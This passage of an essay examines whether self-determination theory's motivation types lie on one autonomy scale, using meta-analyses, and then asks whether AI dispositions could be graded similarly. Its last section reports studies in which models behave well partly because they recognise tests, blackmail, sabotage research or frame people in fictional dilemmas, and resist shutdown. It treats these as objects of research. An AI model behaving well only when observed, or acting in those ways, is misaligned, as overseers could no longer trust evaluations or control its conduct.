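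Howard and colleagues also report criteria that penalise complexity, and these results are more favourable to the index. By the Bayesian information criterion, the RAI beat separate scores in every sample except the Belgian workers. The Akaike criterion favoured separate scores in four of the six samples. Howard and colleagues call these results inconclusive. The extra information in separate scores may still be useful, but in a sample of 200 or 300 people it may be too uncertain to justify several extra predictors.

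However, the RAI sometimes hides interesting results. Volunteers with higher introjected regulation tended to be more adaptable and proactive and to intend to stay, but the index gives introjected regulation a negative weight. Howard and colleagues also describe an earlier study of competitive swimmers in which introjected regulation predicted who was still swimming after one year but not after two. External regulation had no significant effect after one year but predicted dropping out after two, so no single set of weights could represent both years' results.

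Sheldon and colleagues judged the RAI more favourably. They predicted students' well-being from the unweighted RAI and the average of all six subscales, then tested whether adding the separate subscales improved the prediction. For life satisfaction, the first two scores explained between 4.5% and 9.3% of the variance, and the subscales added between 1 and 6 percentage points. Sheldon and colleagues considered these gains relatively small and the RAI a useful summary.

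Their test helped the index somewhat, though, by also including the overall average, which measures the amount of motivation. The overall average predicted students' susceptibility to control by others or by themselves about as strongly as the RAI did. Among the American students explaining why they went to class, it was the stronger predictor (.35 against −.18). Some of this may come from a habit of agreeing with items on both questionnaires. But if the amount of motivation matters too, the results support using two scores more than using one.

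### When one score is defensible

A single score is reasonable when the question is only whether a group's motivation leans more towards autonomy or control. Howard and colleagues accept it for such hypotheses and recognise that researchers with small samples or very short questionnaires may have little choice. Researchers running a diary study, for example, cannot give people 20 items about their motivation several times a day.

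Even then, researchers should check how the types correlate in their own sample before using the index. Ullrich-French and Cox point out that researchers have accepted such varied patterns as support for the continuum that it is unclear when a pattern is bad enough to rule out the index. A cautious researcher would avoid it when external regulation correlates positively with intrinsic motivation, as it did among the American students explaining why they went to class. If the index is appropriate, the unweighted version is enough. Reporting the average of all the subscales beside it would distinguish people with many strong reasons from people with almost none.

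A single score is much harder to defend in studies of internalization. Suppose a building firm stops threatening workers who break safety rules, and their external scores fall from 6 to 3, which raises their RAI by 6 points. At another firm, workers who saw no value in the rules come to believe in them, and their identified scores rise from 1 to 7. This also raises their RAI by 6 points. Only the second firm's workers have internalized anything, and researchers need the separate scores to see the difference.

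The RAI is also a poor basis for decisions about individuals. A supervisor who learns that a roofer scored 0 can't tell whether to explain why the harness matters, stop shouting at her, or do both.

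## Whether outcomes improve steadily along the order

Supporters of the continuum often cite how the types of motivation relate to outcomes. According to self-determination theory, people do better and feel better the more autonomous their motivation is. Correlations with a good outcome, such as effort, should therefore rise from amotivation to intrinsic motivation, and correlations with a bad one, such as anxiety, should fall. Pooled data from students mostly show this pattern. But the pattern is weaker evidence for a single dimension than it looks, and introjected regulation correlates with both good and bad outcomes in a combination that no single dimension can produce.

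### What a single factor predicts

If the types differ only in how autonomous they are, as the single-factor claim implies, each type is related to an outcome only through autonomy. Its correlation with the outcome then equals its loading on autonomy times the correlation between autonomy and the outcome. The correlations should therefore follow the order of the loadings, and no type should improve a prediction once we know how autonomous the person is. The types should also be consistent across outcomes, so if autonomy goes with more effort and less anxiety, any type that goes with more effort should go with less anxiety.

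An even gradient in outcomes does not show that one influence is common to all the types. Suppose that at the invented firm from the first section, enjoyment is the only motive that makes workers careful, and intrinsic scores correlate .60 with carefulness. Identified scores will then correlate .40 with carefulness, introjected scores .20 and external scores 0, because each type overlaps less with intrinsic motivation than the one before. The gradient is perfectly even, although the four types share no common influence and only intrinsic motivation makes workers careful.

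### Seventeen outcomes for students

The largest body of evidence comes from education. Howard, Bureau and colleagues (2021), in *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, pooled 344 samples with 223,209 participants and examined 26 outcomes. *Summary of Meta-Analyses Included*, a table of results from many meta-analyses of the theory, gives their correlations between 17 outcomes and each of the five usual types of motivation, corrected for measurement error.

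| Outcome | Amotivation | External | Introjected | Identified | Intrinsic | Neighbours out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | −.39 | −.10 | .26 | .56 | .69 | — |
| Engagement | −.43 | −.10 | .26 | .57 | .62 | — |
| Vitality | −.36 | −.18 | .13 | .51 | .61 | — |
| Effort | −.41 | −.08 | .25 | .51 | .54 | — |
| Positive feelings | −.29 | −.04 | .13 | .41 | .52 | — |
| Physical activity | −.12 | −.03 | .14 | .31 | .33 | — |
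| Performance, self-reported | −.28 | −.02 | .07 | .29 | .32 | — |
| Performance, objective | −.21 | −.03 | −.01 | .11 | .13 | — |
| Social and emotional functioning | −.25 | −.07 | .05 | .23 | .31 | — |
| Depression | .29 | .08 | .05 | −.14 | −.19 | — |
| Negative feelings | .34 | .22 | .16 | −.16 | −.29 | — |
| Intention to exercise | −.26 | .03 | .25 | .51 | .43 | Identified, intrinsic |
| Intention to continue | −.27 | −.02 | .02 | .31 | .26 | Identified, intrinsic |
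| Absenteeism | .17 | −.01 | −.07 | −.09 | −.08 | Identified, intrinsic |
| Intention to drop out | .52 | −.06 | −.03 | −.27 | −.25 | Both external, introjected and identified, intrinsic |
| Anxiety | .26 | .12 | .13 | −.12 | −.15 | External, introjected |
| Satisfaction | −.23 | .00 | −.01 | .41 | .44 | External, introjected |

Eleven of the 17 outcomes follow the order completely. The other six contain seven reversals between neighbours, none larger than .08. External regulation does not have a better correlation than identified regulation with any of the 17 outcomes. The theory would have failed this test badly if, for instance, students who worked for rewards had put in more effort than students who valued the work.

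The steps are very uneven, though. Averaged over the outcomes, the correlation improves by .24 from amotivation to external regulation, .13 from external to introjected, .25 from introjected to identified, and only .04 from identified to intrinsic. The large third step gives some support to the usual division between controlled and autonomous motivation, which the types' correlations with each other did not support. The small last step fits the doubts in earlier sections about whether intrinsic motivation is more autonomous than acting on one's values.

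All four reversals at the top concern taking part in an activity or continuing it: planning to exercise, planning to continue, planning to drop out, and being absent. Howard, Bureau and colleagues also describe identified regulation as particularly closely related to persistence, which makes sense because people often have to persist through the parts of an activity that aren't enjoyable. But each average behind these reversals comes from 4 to 12 samples, and the samples vary a good deal, so chance could account for any one of the reversals.

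Research on exercise doesn't settle the matter. In the older meta-analysis by Chatzisarantis and colleagues, intentions correlated .67 with intrinsic motivation and .50 with identified regulation, the opposite order from the student result for exercise. The systematic review *Exercise, physical activity, and self-determination theory* gives two sets of percentages for how often identified regulation and intrinsic motivation went with more exercise. The figures are 74% for identified regulation and 62% for intrinsic motivation in one set, but 85% and 92% in the other.

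### How much of the gradient comes from enjoyment alone

The invented firm showed that one type can create a gradient for all the others, and the student data contain a possible real case. Suppose only intrinsic motivation were related to positive feelings in its own right. We could then predict every other type's correlation with positive feelings by multiplying .52, the figure for intrinsic motivation, by that type's correlation with intrinsic motivation. Using the pooled correlations from the 486 samples gives:

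| Type | Positive feelings, predicted | Positive feelings, actual | Negative feelings, predicted | Negative feelings, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | −.25 | −.29 | .14 | .34 |
| External | −.05 | −.04 | .03 | .22 |
| Introjected | .16 | .13 | −.09 | .16 |
| Identified | .44 | .41 | −.25 | −.16 |

For positive feelings, the predictions are within .04 of the actual correlations. The calculation is rough, because it combines students' outcomes with correlations from every area of life, and it doesn't prove that enjoyment is the only motive that matters. But it does mean a smooth gradient across five types may contain little more information than a single correlation plus the order we already knew.

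The same calculation fails for negative feelings. If only enjoyment mattered, introjected regulation would go with slightly fewer negative feelings, but it goes with more. External regulation and amotivation also go with more negative feelings than predicted. Pressure and guilt seem to be linked to feeling bad in some way beyond a lack of enjoyment. Both outcomes follow the order of the continuum perfectly, so the order alone would not have revealed this difference between them.

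### Introjection goes with effort and with anxiety

Students who score higher on introjected regulation report more effort (.25) and engagement (.26), but also more anxiety (.13) and negative feelings (.16). Among the outcome results, this combination is the clearest problem for the single-factor claim, because no position on the scale fits both the effort and the anxiety results. If introjection is autonomous enough to go with more effort, it should go with less anxiety, as identified regulation does, and if it is controlled enough to go with more anxiety, it should go with less effort, as external regulation does (−.08).

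The obvious explanation is that guilt and pride get people to act but make them uneasy while they do it. A roofer who dreads feeling ashamed of herself may clip on her safety harness every time and go home tense. Some introjected items concern pride and others shame, so their average may also combine a mostly pleasant motive with a mostly unpleasant one. Either way, a single autonomy score omits relevant information.

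A habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements could explain at most part of this pattern. Someone who agrees with most statements will report guilt, effort and anxiety alike, but this habit should also make external regulation correlate positively with effort, and it doesn't.

Introjected regulation also has mixed results in health research. Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Determination Theory Applied to Health Contexts*, pooled 184 data sets and found that autonomous motivation went with better health. Howard and colleagues, in their comparison of scoring methods, point out that introjected regulation also went with more exercise and positive feelings in this meta-analysis. They contrast these results with its links to burnout and anxiety. Bureau and colleagues report that, at work, intrinsic motivation, identified regulation and amotivation are consistently linked to vitality, exhaustion,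 commitment and plans to leave, while introjected and external regulation have mixed links to them.

Sorting the types into autonomous and controlled motivation does not restore a single scale. Donald and colleagues (2021), whose results appear in *Summary of Meta-Analyses Included*, pooled studies of how people treat others. Autonomy correlated .28 with helpful behaviour and −.08 with antisocial behaviour, while controlled motivation correlated .05 and .16. If controlled motivation were simply the opposite of autonomy, it should have had a clear negative correlation with helpful behaviour and only a weak correlation with antisocial behaviour. Instead, autonomy was related mainly to helpful behaviour and controlled motivation mainly to antisocial behaviour.

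### Voters and swimmers

Some studies have become standard examples of exceptions to the gradient. Howard and colleagues cite Losier and Koestner (1999) on voting, and studies of academic performance, job proficiency and proactivity at work, as evidence that identified regulation can matter at least as much as intrinsic motivation.

Voting is a good test case because someone can enjoy following a campaign and still stay at home on election day, whereas someone who thinks the result matters has a reason to vote. Similarly, few roofers enjoy wearing a harness, so valuing safety should predict whether they wear one better than enjoyment does. Whether intrinsic motivation or identified regulation predicts an outcome more strongly may therefore depend on whether the outcome is itself enjoyable. In the student data, intrinsic motivation has its largest leads over identified regulation for enjoyment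 and negative feelings (.13 each), positive feelings (.11) and vitality (.10).

The other example is Pelletier and colleagues' (2001) study of dropout among competitive swimmers. Its results changed between the first year and the second, which counts against giving each type of motivation a fixed weight.

This result is weak evidence against the order, however, because introjected regulation did better than external regulation both times. After one year, introjected regulation helped and external regulation had no significant effect. After two years, introjected regulation had no significant effect and external regulation hurt. The point on the continuum at which motivation stopped being useful seems to have moved up over time. Even this shift is uncertain, because one effect can be significant and another not when the two are almost the same size.

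Environmentally responsible behaviour is a more serious exception, though it has attracted less attention. For Osbaldiston (2005), *Summary of Meta-Analyses Included* lists correlations with this behaviour of .02 for external, −.01 for introjected and .02 for identified motivation. None of these types is related to the behaviour, so they show no order. Perhaps recycling depends more on whether there is a bin nearby than on why people care. The theory is compatible with some behaviour having other causes, but the result illustrates that people do not always act on what they value.

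### Are the exceptions only refinements?

Defenders of the continuum regard the gradient as the main finding and the exceptions as added detail. Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024) write that more autonomous forms of motivation consistently go with desirable outcomes. Ryan and colleagues argue that the meta-analyses support how the theory classifies motivation, and Bureau and colleagues cite both the order of the correlations and the distinct pattern of each type as support.

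This is a persuasive defence of the order. The reversals are small and mostly involve types that are close together, and the theory does not require guilt to be harmful in every respect. Weak correlations for the middle types are also consistent with the order, because a type near the middle of a scale should be only weakly related to anything the scale predicts.

The pattern of outcomes doesn't support a single dimension. Introjection correlates with both effort and anxiety, and one of those correlations has the opposite sign to the one a single factor predicts. Separate scores for each type of motivation also predict outcomes better than one index does, and the specific factors in bifactor models add to what the general factor predicts. Howard, Bureau and colleagues estimated how much each type contributes to predicting students' outcomes, and concluded that two particular types, identified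 regulation and intrinsic motivation, are probably the most important for adjusting to school.

Counting both patterns as successes also has the same drawback as the semi-radex, since almost any result will fit. The theory's falsifiable prediction is that people who value an activity will fare better than people who do it under outside pressure. This has held up well on average, though individual samples vary. In the student data, for example, the correlation between introjected regulation and satisfaction averages −.01, with a standard deviation of about .33 across populations.

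### What self-reports add to the gradient

Most of this evidence comes from asking people about their motives and their outcomes at the same time, and some outcomes are hardly separate from the motives. For example, intrinsic motivation correlates .69 with enjoyment, but a strong correlation is expected because intrinsic motivation is measured by asking people whether they enjoy the activity.

Academic performance is a more useful comparison because researchers have measured it with both self-reports and objective data. The correlations follow the same order in both cases, but from amotivation to intrinsic motivation they rise by .60 for self-reported performance and only .34 for objective performance.

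A similar thing happens with salespeople. *Summary of Meta-Analyses Included* gives results from Good and colleagues (2022), who compared intrinsic motivation with extrinsic motivation as a whole:

| How performance was measured | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson's own rating | .19 | .44 |
| Objective measures | .15 | .19 |
| Manager's rating | .11 | .12 |

Intrinsic motivation has a large lead when salespeople rate themselves and almost none when somebody else rates them. People who enjoy selling may think better of their own work, or some people may rate themselves favourably on everything. The rows come from different studies, so other differences between those studies may also matter. Still, the first row alone would greatly overstate how much a firm benefits when its salespeople enjoy their jobs.

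Correlations from a single occasion also can't show whether motivation affects outcomes or outcomes affect motivation. Good marks may lead students to enjoy a subject, and failing may lead them to stop seeing the point of it. Following people over time, as Pelletier and colleagues did, helps establish the direction, and experiments help more.

Experiments change the types of motivation in the predicted order. Kelso and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of programmes that tried to get schoolchildren to be more active. Relative to other children, participants' amotivation fell by .21 standard deviations and external regulation by .11, while introjected regulation rose by .10, identified regulation by .38 and intrinsic motivation by .42. Each figure comes from between 4 and 11 studies. These results are better evidence than correlations would be that the same influences affect the types to different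 degrees, although children who liked a programme might also give more cheerful answers about every kind of reason.

Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021) looked at health programmes based on self-determination theory. By the end of the programmes, participants' autonomous motivation had improved by .30 standard deviations relative to comparison groups and their health behaviour by .45, while controlled motivation had barely changed (.07). At later follow-ups, the gains in autonomous motivation and health behaviour were .18 and .28. So programmes that increase autonomous motivation also tend to improve behaviour. We can't tell from these results which type of motivation was responsible, because the programmes raise several types at once, along with people's confidence and the support they receive.

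### Why external regulation predicts so little

External regulation is nearly unrelated to students' performance, perhaps because rewards and punishments don't matter much for grades. Chanal and colleagues' study of psychology students suggests another possibility, that the questionnaires may measure external regulation badly.

For each of seven types of motivation, one study of 314 students divided the variation that its model explained into a part common to the whole degree program, a part specific to each course, and a part due to the particular item.

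| Type | Whole degree | Specific course | Particular item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (stimulation) | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Intrinsic (achievement) | 19% | 51% | 30% |
| Identified | 22% | 53% | 25% |
| Introjected (seeking pride) | 19% | 24% | 57% |
| Introjected (avoiding shame) | 11% | 15% | 74% |
| External (seeking rewards) | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| External (avoiding punishment) | 6% | 29% | 65% |

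For controlled motivation, about two-thirds of the explained variation comes from individual items rather than the type they are supposed to measure. Chanal and colleagues found similar results when they gave Sheldon and colleagues' questionnaire to 589 students. The figures for the external types are the least certain because the model often failed to reach a solution for them, and those for avoiding punishment come from only 795 of 5,000 resampled data sets.

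These differences could produce part of the gradient in outcomes. An earlier study of children aged 6 to 9, which Chanal and colleagues describe, compared motivation for maths, reading and writing. Intrinsic motivation for one subject correlated only .36 on average with intrinsic motivation for another, compared with .76 for identified regulation and .86 for controlled motivation. A child's controlled motivation is therefore almost the same in every subject, so it can explain little of why she does better in maths than in writing. Intrinsic motivation varies more between subjects, which gives it an advantage in predicting marks in a particular subject, whether or not autonomy itself makes any difference. This would make the controlled types weaker predictors, but it doesn't explain why introjection goes with more anxiety or amotivation with worse results.

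The problem with the questionnaire items may be more damaging. In a 2020 study of 579 secondary school pupils, Chanal and Paumier found that items about getting good grades or avoiding bad ones were associated with higher grades, while the other controlled items were associated with lower ones. Averaging the two kinds of item can leave a correlation near zero, and Chanal and colleagues suggest this may be why external regulation predicts so little in the student meta-analysis. If they are right, two reasons at the same point on the continuum can have opposite associations with the same outcome.

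## Whether AI dispositions could be graded on one internalization scale

AI developers also want to know whether good conduct would continue without the pressure that produces it. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Developers could conceivably grade models on a scale like the relative autonomy continuum. Models that behave well only for a reward or while somebody is watching would rank lowest, and models whose good conduct follows from a coherent set of values would rank highest. The scale would describe patterns of behaviour, so a model would not need to feel guilt or pride to be graded on it.

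Suppose researchers measured each model's conduct without reward, without observation, in unfamiliar cases and when values conflict. The four claims about the continuum would then become:

- *Order claim:* the measures have a stable order, and neighbouring measures correlate more across models than distant ones.
- *Spacing claim:* the steps between grades have fixed sizes, so that a rise from grade 1 to grade 2 means as much as a rise from 3 to 4, whoever built the model.
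- *Single-factor claim:* one quantity accounts for the correlations among all the measures, and training that raises it improves conduct on every one of them.
- *Position claim:* a model has one location on the scale, whether it is chatting or operating software, and whatever role a user gives it.

### Why the results for people do not carry over

The claim that types of motivation fall in order along the continuum has held up fairly well for people, but the evidence consists of correlations across individuals. Pupils who enjoy schoolwork also tend to value it, perhaps because the same homes and schools encourage both. Language models have no such upbringing, and developers may train one disposition without the other. A scale for AI would need to be tested separately, using correlations across many models or many stages of training.

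Asking the same few models more questions does not solve this. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 258,097 answers but treated the sample size as 25, the number of models. With 25 models, a correlation of .60 has a 95% confidence interval from about .27 to .80, and a correlation of .30 has one from −.11 to .62. The sample could easily show distant measures correlating more strongly than neighbouring ones, even if the reverse were true.

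Correlations across training stages may also differ from correlations across finished models. If training gradually improves two kinds of conduct, they will rise together from stage to stage even if they are unrelated across finished models. Similarly, height and vocabulary both increase as a child grows, but tall adults don't know many more words than short ones.

### Five models rate their own motivation

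Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do 1,305 tasks. The tasks ranged from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of .88 between two ratings of the same task. They also predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session, and correlated .33 with the quality of its work, as judged by another language model.

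The models also rated five components of their motivation for each task. Interest, challenge and value formed one factor, which Nahum and colleagues call "want", while mastery and fear formed another, "able". The two factors correlated at .66.

This result concerns differences between tasks. The tasks the models rated as interesting and worthwhile were usually also ones they rated themselves able to do. The result can't show whether models differ from each other along one dimension or two, and five models would be too few to find out.

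The study also did not measure the regulations, because no component tested whether a model would do a task for a reward, out of guilt or because of its values. Reward, punishment, guilt and purpose appeared only in sentences that the researchers added before a task, such as a promise of $1,000 for completing it. Every sentence meant to motivate raised the models' ratings, and offering money or threatening punishment also made models choose a task more often. To learn about internalization, researchers would have to withdraw the money or the threat and see whether the models still did the task.

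### Questionnaires written for people

A model's answers to an existing motivation questionnaire might not mean what a person's answers mean. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must first establish *measurement invariance*, meaning that the items measure the same thing in models and people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) asks for equally strong evidence before researchers compare models with each other. It treats the collapse of a questionnaire's expected factors as a strong sign that invariance fails. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes studies that found this collapse in personality tests, where models' answers produced arbitrary factors that did not match those in human data.

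Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, identify one likely cause. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire in which roughly half the items run in the opposite direction. For neuroticism, some items describe worrying and others staying calm. Among nearly 21,000 people, average agreement with the two kinds of item correlated −.82, as it should. Among the models it correlated +.68, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. Across five personality traits, this response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, but only 9% to 16% of those between people. The bias was weaker in the most capable models but did not disappear.

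Motivation questionnaires are especially prone to this bias because their subscales seldom include reversed items. Suppose a habit of agreeing produced 85% of the variation in every subscale score, and the other 15% followed the pooled human correlations. External regulation and intrinsic motivation would then correlate .85 + (.15 × −.09) = .84, and identified regulation and intrinsic motivation would correlate .98. A researcher would find one very strong factor, which would measure the tendency to agree with questionnaire items. The usual Relative Autonomy Index would cancel out this tendency because its weights add up to zero, but it would then depend entirely on the other 15% and any error in it.

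A strong factor can also reflect what models tend to claim about themselves. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily models attributed inner experiences to themselves, and partly how socially desirable their answers were. This could badly distort a measure of internalization. A model that denies having feelings would reject "I would feel guilty" and "because it's fun" but might accept "because it is important", and would then appear to have strong identified regulation regardless of how it behaved.

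Writing new items for language models does not remove the problem. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, and found five reliable factors that reappeared when the analysis was repeated on separate answers. But the models' scores correlated only .09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour. The human ratings correlated .51 with ratings by other language models, so they were informative enough to detect agreement. People rated caution most reliably, yet their ratings of it correlated −.14 with the models' descriptions of their own caution.

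*Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes an earlier example of the same gap. One model scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire but 5 when raters judged its responses to realistic situations. Nahum and colleagues did find that self-ratings predicted choices, but they compared tasks within each model. A model's self-ratings may predict which tasks it would choose but show little about how it differs from other models, so behaviour is the better starting point for a scale that compares models.

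### A general factor in behaviour

The closest existing test of a single factor is Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 models' behaviour in 904 scenarios. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours, including honesty under pressure and acceptance of shutdown. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and a factor analysis found a general factor. Self-preservation was the exception, because models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on the general factor.

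Narrower behaviour can look even more unified. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed how models respond to harmful requests and found that one dimension dominated, whatever the kind of harm. But all these requests call for a refusal, so the result is little evidence of whether refusing correlates with other behaviour, such as admitting a mistake.

A general factor of good behaviour need not be internalization. A company that spends heavily on safety training may improve many behaviours at once, even if they depend on different things inside the model. Petrova and Burden also used one language model to judge every scenario, so any general leniency towards some models would strengthen the factor. The judge's scores correlated .84 with those of human raters, but the judge and the raters rarely identified the same faults. This matters little for ranking models by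 their conduct, but grading internalization requires knowing what the conduct depends on.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score of the 24 models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's own tests, partly because it was good at recognizing tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention may have disrupted the model in other ways, but some of its good conduct probably depended on recognizing that it was being tested.

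### Does trained conduct carry over to new situations?

Training experiments test the single-factor claim more directly than correlations do, because researchers can improve one kind of conduct and see whether other kinds change too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

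| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models did about equally well in the dilemmas but differed in separate, broader audits. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, whereas the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Grading the models on the dilemmas alone would have missed this difference.

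This does not rule out a broad underlying quantity. Mathematical ability exists even though a pupil can raise her mark by memorizing past exam papers without learning much mathematics. In bifactor terms, training on similar dilemmas may have raised a factor specific to that test, while training on advice may have raised a more general one.

Kutasov and colleagues also found signs of a single underlying quantity when they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Across the experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content. However, these models differed mainly in how much of this training they received and which documents it used, so more training could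 have improved all three scores even if no single quantity underlies them. And at a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, improved recall of the constitution without improving the open-ended answers.

The position claim also has problems here. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when researchers asked what "you" think than when they asked what "Claude" thinks. Anyone assigning a grade would have to specify which of these cases it described.

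Models given the same final training on conduct can adopt different values in new cases if they were first trained on different documents about the values they were meant to have (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

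Together, these results suggest that AI dispositions involve several quantities, possibly including one that affects conduct across many situations. Conduct on cases like those in training can improve almost independently of conduct elsewhere. The experiments did not measure the other situations separately, so it is still unclear whether conduct in all of them depends on one quantity.

### A proposed test

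The following design is a proposal. It would measure one kind of conduct, such as honestly reporting failed work, because a model may have internalized some values and not others. Each measure would use many scenarios:

1. *Removed reward.* The model has good evidence that an honest report will not improve its score.
2. *Removed observation.* The scenario looks like ordinary use, or researchers suppress the model's recognition of tests.
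3. *Unfamiliar cases.* The task, format and tools differ from those in training.
4. *Conflicts between values.* Honesty competes with another value the model is meant to have, such as sparing a user distress, and researchers check whether it settles similar conflicts in a consistent way.

The measures correspond only loosely to the regulations, and none corresponds to intrinsic motivation. Removing rewards or observation would expose external regulation. Unfamiliar cases would expose something like introjection, where the model follows a rule but can't extend it. Conflicts would test for integration.

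Speaking up should be the right choice in some scenarios and holding back in others. Otherwise a model that reports problems indiscriminately would look honest, much as a model that agrees with every item can appear to have a personality. Researchers should judge models by what they do more than by the reasons they write down. Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so written reasons may become less informative.

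Researchers would then compare the correlations with patterns like these invented ones:

| Pair of measures | One shared quantity | Overlap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and observation | .72 | .67 |
| Observation and unfamiliar cases | .56 | .67 |
| Unfamiliar cases and conflicts | .42 | .67 |
| Reward and unfamiliar cases | .63 | .33 |
| Observation and conflicts | .48 | .33 |
| Reward and conflicts | .54 | .00 |

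The first pattern comes from a single factor with loadings of .9, .8, .7 and .6. It passes the tetrad rule but breaks the order, because conduct in conflicts correlates most with conduct without reward, the measure furthest from it in that order. The second pattern, which matches the invented firm's in the first section, follows the order but fails the tetrad rule. If the results were ordered, Guttman's product rule would show whether they formed a perfect simplex.

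The theory doesn't determine whether removed reward or removed observation should come first, so two of the twelve possible orders would count as a success, and one of them would turn up by chance a sixth of the time if all orders were equally likely. A convincing result would therefore have to be replicated in a second set of models. Researchers would also need many more models than the 24 or 25 in the studies above, from different developers, and would have to check that general ability did not explain the correlations. With 200 independent models, the confidence interval for a correlation of .30 would run from about .17 to .42. It would be wider if some of the 200 were closely related versions of one model.

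### One grade or a profile

A single grade makes models easy to compare. A company choosing between two models wants to know which is safer, and a regulator may need a minimum standard. Petrova and Burden rank all 24 models by one average, and 78% of the pairs differ significantly. Averaging several measures also reduces error, and if one quantity explained those measures, the average would lose little information.

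The case for a profile is that models with the same average can have different faults, a problem the Relative Autonomy Index also has with people. One model might behave badly only when it thinks nobody is watching, and another only when honesty conflicts with kindness. The two would need different fixes, and the first would be harder to catch in ordinary tests.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses a profile for a related purpose. It summarizes the values Claude expressed in 300,000 conversations along four axes. One axis runs from emotional warmth to rigour. But a midpoint on such an axis is ambiguous, like an index score of 0.

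A sensible compromise would be to publish all four measures and use the lowest as the headline grade, so that good conduct when observed could not make up for bad conduct when unobserved. However, the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If a model's true score were 80% on every measure, and each estimate had a standard error of 4 points, its lowest score would average about 76%.
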